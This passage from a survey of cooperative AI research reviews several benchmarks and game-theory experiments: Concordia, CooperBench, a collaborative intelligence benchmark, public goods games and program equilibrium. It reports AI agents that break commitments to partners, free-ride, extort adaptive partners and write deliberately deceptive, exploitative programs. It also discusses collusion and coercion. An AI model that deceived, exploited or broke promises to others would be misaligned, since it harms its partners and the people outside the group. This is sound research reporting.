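The strongest models did well without help. Some weaker models improved with it, but weaker models also made more false predictions about their partners, which could worsen coordination. Kostka and Chudziak did not test for statistical significance, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Their experiment usefully switched predictions about others on and off within the same model, but it did not measure how accurate those predictions were, and the result also depended on communication and planning. All three agents had the same goal, so motive played little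 part.

Xie and colleagues also found mixed effects when they asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before acting. GPT-5.4 gained about 9 points per 50-round match as the hider but had no clear gain as the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider against a simple opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a losing one. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because the games with and without written predictions also differed in other ways.

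### The Concordia measure of cooperative intelligence

Predicting others is only one part of cooperative intelligence. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues proposed a way to test the whole ability in language-model agents, using Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. A language model acts as the "game master", which reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens.

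The agent under test is called the focal agent, and the others are its background co-players. A scenario is a combination

G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩,

where E is the rules of the environment, ρ is the strategy of the background co-players, and m is one of two modes. As in Melting Pot, copies of the focal agent can be in the majority (resident mode), or the focal agent can be in the minority (visitor mode). The focal agent's score is

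s(G, π),

where π is its policy. Smith and colleagues define the score as the proportion of agents in the group that play cooperative strategies. In the contest where they used the measure, it was the focal agent's own reward, as judged by a language model.

An agent's own reward is a fair measure of cooperation only if the agent can't do well by being selfish. The researchers therefore tried to design scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. Suppose a fruit seller paid 1 coin for an apple that is worth 3 to a buyer. Any price between 1 and 3 benefits both, and an agent that holds out for too much gets nothing. But the seller earns more at 2.9 coins than at 2, although the total gain is 2 coins either way, so the reward also reflects how hard the agent bargains.

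Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which inspired this one, combines an agent's results in every computable environment into a single number. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains, it gives more weight to simpler environments, and nobody can use it directly to test a real agent. Smith and colleagues give no formula for combining scores across scenarios and mainly ranked agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

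### The Concordia contest

The contest, held in late 2024, had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. The teams competed by writing the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions the model was prompted to answer before acting.

There were five kinds of situation:

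- contestants in a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt
- friends with different preferences choose a pub, and some pubs may be closed
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final ranking used 14 they had not seen. These varied the time, place, number of players and background co-players. Some included co-players that offered no opportunity to cooperate, to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited.

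The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible score in each scenario and 1 is the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the researchers labelled each situation with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

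The rankings also depended on who was playing. The top five agents and the baseline played one another in a final round. The agent that had ranked first came last by Elo rating, below the baseline, and the winner had ranked fourth. The winning team had designed its agent to look for common ground between the other agents while still pursuing its own profit.

Smith and colleagues describe several weaknesses. Some teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the low final scores may partly reflect designs that fitted those scenarios too closely. The 14 scenarios cover only a small part of social life, all of it in text. Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless output, and the researchers had no results from other models. The scores come from agents built on one small model in 2024, and stronger models might do much better.

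Performance in the contest depends on communication, planning and motive as well as on predicting others. Many teams reported that their agents struggled to infer others' intentions or acted differently from what they had said. Several agents explicitly reasoned about others' goals or beliefs, including those that ranked second, third and tenth in the first round. But the entries differed in too many other ways to show whether this reasoning helped.

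### Two programmers or one?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more practical test of whether two agents can divide a job between them. It gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded only if the researchers could merge both sets of changes and the result passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent did the work of both.

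Two GPT-5 agents working together succeeded about 25% of the time, as did two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, roughly half the success rate of one agent working alone. Across the five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average than single agents. On a separate set of 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating, which helped them avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly increase their success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the two parts didn't work together.

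Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it were not |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Poor communication | 26% | Agents left out important information or did not answer questions |

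In one example of the first cause, agent A said it would use a function that agent B was writing, and B said exactly where it would put its code. A then wrote its part as if B's code would not exist. This resembles a failure of functional theory of mind, since A had the information it needed to predict the result and didn't use it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute by teaching models to distrust claims they can't check. But an agent that can't see its partner's work has to rely on what the partner says.

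CooperBench tests prediction together with communication, planning and keeping promises. The list of causes partly separates these skills, but it relies on the researchers' judgement about a small sample. The comparison with a single agent is also slightly unequal, because an agent working alone sees both sets of instructions and all the changes, while each member of a pair sees only half. Two people might also do worse than one under the same conditions, but the tests included only AI agents. Khatua and colleagues published the tests in January 2026, and newer models may have improved since then.

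### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tried to separate teamwork from general ability. Their benchmark, which they published in November 2026, has 240 tasks that cover eight aspects of teamwork. The tasks come from sources such as accident reports, medical cases, coding problems and negotiations. Each model does every task in three versions:

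1. **Alone.** The model has all the information and no teammates.
2. **Normal team.** It works with one to four teammates, who behave well.
3. **Test.** One teammate creates a problem, for example by pressing the model to take an unsafe shortcut or by withholding a key fact.

Each model is scored only on tasks it can solve alone, so a failure is unlikely to come from a lack of ability at the task itself. The teammate who causes the problem follows a branching script. Other language models classify what the tested model says, which determines the teammate's next line. A program then checks the final result.

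Wu and colleagues tested 18 models, eleven closed and seven with publicly available weights. They use the term "frontier models" for five of them, which are the first five in this table. The scores are percentages, and each model used its default reasoning setting:

| Model | Overall | Handling conflict | Emotional intelligence | Sharing information | Resisting unsafe pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
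| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 30 | 53 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 16 | 43 | 91 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 19 | 37 | 87 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 8 | 56 | 92 | 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.3 | 9 | 37 | 74 | 95 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.6 | 45 | 13 | 24 | 94 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30.6 | 53 | 6 | 18 | 56 |

The frontier models scored at least 95% in normal teams, but their scores fell by 20 to 32 points when a teammate caused a problem. Letting a model reason for longer added at most 5.7 points. Gemini 4 Argon with more reasoning had the highest overall score, 82.2. Models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates.

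### What the conflict score measures

The frontier models did worst at handling conflict. In these tests, a teammate demands its own split of the items and threatens to leave. Suppose the model and its teammate have three bottles of water and three bundles of firewood to share. Each bottle is worth 5 points to the model and 3 to the teammate, and each bundle is worth 3 to the model and 5 to the teammate. The best deal gives the model all the water and the teammate all the firewood, for a total of 30 points. If the teammate also demands two of the bottles and the model gives in, the total falls to 26.

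A model scores 1 if it reaches the best deal for the team, 0.5 if it stands firm without reaching that deal, and 0 if it gives in. The frontier models reached the best deal in 14% of conflicts. Since their average score was about 0.16, they must have given in about four times out of five.

The scoring also lets a model get 50% by always refusing and never finding the best deal. That would beat all five frontier models, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show a better understanding of what the teammate needs. Nemotron 3 Ultra got the highest conflict score in the table but was second to last of the 18 models overall.

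A model that gives in may have correctly inferred that its teammate is angry and wants more, then conceded to avoid further conflict. The conflict tests therefore don't show whether the failures came from prediction, negotiation or motive.

The information-sharing tests come closer to measuring how well a model understands others. In these tests, a teammate knows the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realise that it matters, so the model has to find out what the teammate knows. Four of the five frontier models scored 87% or more. But a model could pass by asking everyone for everything they know, without inferring what any teammate knows or believes.

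## Does better understanding make agents more cooperative?

An agent that understands others can use that understanding to help or exploit them. Some of the agents described earlier learned to extort partners that adapted to them, and the world model in the apple patch predicted attacks on the other agent. Dafoe and colleagues raise this problem in a 2020 paper.

### How cooperative skills can do harm

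When the members of a group cooperate better, people outside it may suffer. For example, online reputation systems help criminals decide whom to trust, which leaves their victims worse off. Two shops that learn to anticipate each other's prices may stop undercutting each other, which raises their profits at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues point to research suggesting that pricing algorithms could make such collusion more likely even if the firms never communicate.

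Understanding also helps with coercion, the use of threats or force to get something from somebody, because a threat works better when it targets a weakness. Other cooperative skills have the same problem. An agent that learns to send messages others will believe can also send false messages, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

It may be impossible to completely separate the cooperative uses of understanding from the coercive ones, because cooperation often relies on coercion. Two firms that sign a contract can trust each other partly because a court will punish whichever breaks it. Competition between groups also pushes their members to cooperate, so training agents in competing teams might teach them both skills at once.

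### Backward induction in three rounds

Better understanding can also make cooperation harder for the agents themselves. Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly three times. As before, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. They can work backwards from the end:

1. **Round 3.** Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who knows that the game ends here will defect.
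2. **Round 2.** Cooperating now makes sense only if it might be rewarded in round 3. If Row knows that Column knows the length of the game, Row expects Column to defect in round 3 whatever happens, so Row defects now.
3. **Round 1.** Row defects if it expects Column to defect in round 2 regardless. To expect this, Row has to know that Column knows that Row knows the length of the game.

The same goes for Column. Both defect throughout and get 0, when each could have had 3. A three-round game therefore takes three levels of knowledge to unravel completely, and a ten-round game takes ten. The players must also know, to the same depth, that both are rational.

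Now suppose the third level is missing, so that Row thinks Column may be unsure whether Row knows when the game ends. Column might then cooperate in round 2, hoping for a reward in round 3. Cooperating in round 1 lowers Row's payoff by 0.5, and Column's cooperation in round 2 raises it by 1.5. Row should therefore cooperate in round 1 if doing so raises the probability that Column cooperates in round 2 by more than 1/3. In this case, both players can be better off knowing less about each other.

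Language models can recite this argument, but most don't fully act on it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, so it seems to have applied only the first step of the argument. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the start, as full backward induction predicts, but a model that defects out of habit would play the same way.

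de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar differences in a 20-round game with scripted partners. When the partner was generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Over the whole game, however, they cooperated at nearly the same rate (57% and 54%). GPT-5.2 could take advantage of the last round without letting the earlier cooperation unravel.

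### Do people give more when they have less time to think?

Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people played a public goods game. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the members. Each person earns the most by giving nothing, even though the group as a whole earns the most when everyone gives everything. In the original experiments, published in 2012, people who had to decide quickly gave more than people who had to wait. The researchers concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection makes some of them more selfish.

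Later evidence has weakened this conclusion. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found a difference of less than half a percentage point when they counted everyone who took part. The difference was about 10 points when they counted only people who had obeyed the time limits. But about two thirds of those told to decide quickly had missed the deadline. Leaving them out makes the two groups hard to compare, because slower people may be less generous whether or not anyone hurries them.

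### Reasoning models that free-ride

A similar question arises with reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran a one-round public goods game that doubled the contributions of groups of four. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to break the decision into 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, so their content may have influenced the result. In one trial, the last step was to ensure its own self-interest.

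They also compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials:

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

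Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every case, but only slightly for Claude. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. In a ten-round version of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without making one.

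In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Agents also chose between two groups. In one, members could pay a token to give another member an extra token or to take three away from them. The instructions explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

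The table counts an agent as free-riding in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
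| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The five reasoning versions in the table contributed less than the other four models. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. It had understood the game, since each token contributed in a group of seven returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver. But if everyone contributed all 20 of their tokens, each would get back 32.

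But o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more, so reasoning doesn't always seem to make models selfish. It also earned less, perhaps because it used more punishment relative to rewards. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

### Is reasoning the cause?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reasoning is only part of the explanation. It tested six models on four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. When the models played a dilemma only once, all the newer ones nearly always defected, including two that were not reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. The models that defected were following their instructions, so the result is little evidence of what they would do with a different goal.

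Better understanding can also increase cooperation when cooperating is in an agent's own interest. De Melo and colleagues tested models on a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. Older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, and some defected to match their partner. Newer reasoning models always cooperated. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations also differ in size and training, so the improvement may not come from reasoning.

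In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation rates than its size or reasoning ability did. The models were similarly good at coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the effect of the developer to differences in training, although the study could not test the cause directly.

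The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model in social dilemmas lasting up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Seeing more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but only 21% when it could see eighty.

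The content of the history seems to have caused much of the decline. In one game, cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced most of an eighty-round history with invented records of cooperation. A long record of defection may help an agent predict more defection, but it can also keep both players from trying anything else. A long history usually reduced cooperation more in models that wrote out their reasoning than in models that answered directly, perhaps because they spent more of their reasoning listing past defections.

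Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from the public goods game. With an eighty-round history, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a trust game it had not trained on. This suggests that forward-looking reasoning can support cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. It also played only with copies of itself, so it is unclear whether it could protect itself from a defector.

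### What a commitment adds

Another objection is that agents often fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to understanding. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains half a point by defecting, even if both know everything about the game and each other. In SovSim, the king's ability to take everything did more to empty the pool than any mistake about how the pool would regrow.

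A conditional commitment can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing what either player wants. Suppose Row makes a binding promise to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then has only two possible outcomes to choose from:

| Column's choice | Row's response | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

Row's promise now makes cooperating the better choice for Column, but Column has to understand Row well enough to know about the promise and believe it. If Column assigns probability p to the promise being real, and expects Row to defect otherwise, cooperating is worth p − 0.5(1 − p) and defecting is worth 0. Column should therefore cooperate only if p is above 1/3.

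### Programs that read each other

Row also needs a way to make its choice depend on Column's when both choose at the same time. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a solution in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. If neither player can do better by submitting a different program, the pair of programs is a "program equilibrium".

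The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 1. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 0. But this arrangement is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will still defect against each other if their code differs.

A program called εGroundedFairBot is more flexible. It cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends, after about 100 levels on average. The programs at the earlier levels each copy that move, so both cooperate.

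With the payoffs above, a program that cooperates with probability q against εGroundedFairBot gets an average of

1.5(0.01 + 0.99q) − 0.5q = 0.015 + 0.985q.

Always defecting therefore earns 0.015, compared with 1 for always cooperating. εGroundedFairBot predicts the other program's choice very accurately, but uses the prediction to carry out a commitment rather than to choose a best response, which would always be to defect.

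In practice, it has been hard to write programs that can reliably analyse each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best entries in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code ignored their opponents' code, because analysing it was too unreliable. Language models may now do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones.

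Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs and revise them after reading their opponent's latest program. They told some agents to avoid exploitation and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs that attempted exploitation most often, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The other agents could also read the code, and those told to avoid exploitation mostly used what they read to protect themselves.

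### Contracts, mediators and norms

Tewolde and colleagues compared several institutions that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. One is a contract. Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree that a lone defector must transfer 1 unit of payoff to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 0.5 instead of 1.5, and cooperating with a defector earns 0.5 instead of −0.5. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

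They also tested a mediator, which plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it and follows a plan that everyone can see in advance. In the other versions, agents played repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. The table shows the average result across four dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result for a simulated population in which the more successful models became more common.

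| Institution | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with their past behaviour | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with their past partners' behaviour too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Institutions made a large difference even though the agents had the same selfish instructions in every version. Extra information about the partners' past partners did not help and may have made things worse.

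Agents still had to understand the institutions to benefit from them. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without an institution, but it scored only 0.24 with a mediator, compared with more than 0.85 for both versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all of these institutions except the simpler reputation system can support cooperation at every stage of play. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so agents still need some reason to expect others to cooperate.

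Norms can give agents a reason to cooperate. Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, and colleagues have since argued that people often decide what to do by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Other people's approval and disapproval keep the norm in place. On this view, people can cooperate without knowing one another's preferences or even agreeing on what they value. The fishers with a village rule of 10 tons a month don't need to know why their neighbours fish. They do have to recognise when the rule applies and make the simple prediction that others will object if they break it.

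### Which skills help more than they harm?

Dafoe and colleagues present understanding as one of four capabilities, alongside communication, commitment and institutions. They never claimed that understanding is enough for cooperation, which is the idea these objections count against.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that broad improvements in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, whereas if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains may largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve may win as often as before. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller, more parasitic ones, both in evolution and in human history. They present this as a hypothesis, and it depends on the skills being widely shared, because an agent much better than everyone else at understanding others could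 still exploit them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore favours differential progress, which means advancing skills that help cooperation more than they help agents do harm. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the ability to use cheap talk may be one such skill, because agents can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit them. The ability to use trusted mediators may be another, as may the ability to make contracts that bind everyone. A commitment by one side alone is less clearly cooperative, because it can also be a threat. Understanding others is harder to classify, because an agent may not be able to stop someone else from studying it.

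Researchers could test whether a skill helps cooperation by improving it in one agent, keeping that agent's goal the same, and measuring how everyone's rewards change, including those of outsiders. Suppose two agents normally earn 10 each. If the skill lets both earn 12, it helps cooperation. If it lets its user earn 14 but leaves the other with 5, it helps exploitation and lowers the total. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with both agents using the skill to see whether the harm disappears.

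None of the experiments described here measures whether better understanding helps agents cooperate more than it helps them compete. ToM2Vec, the system that learned to represent its partner's reasoning, comes close. In the word game Decrypto, the same training improved its results both with teammates and against rivals. But decoding a teammate's clues and intercepting a rival's are different tasks, so the scores don't show whether the training helped cooperation or competition more.
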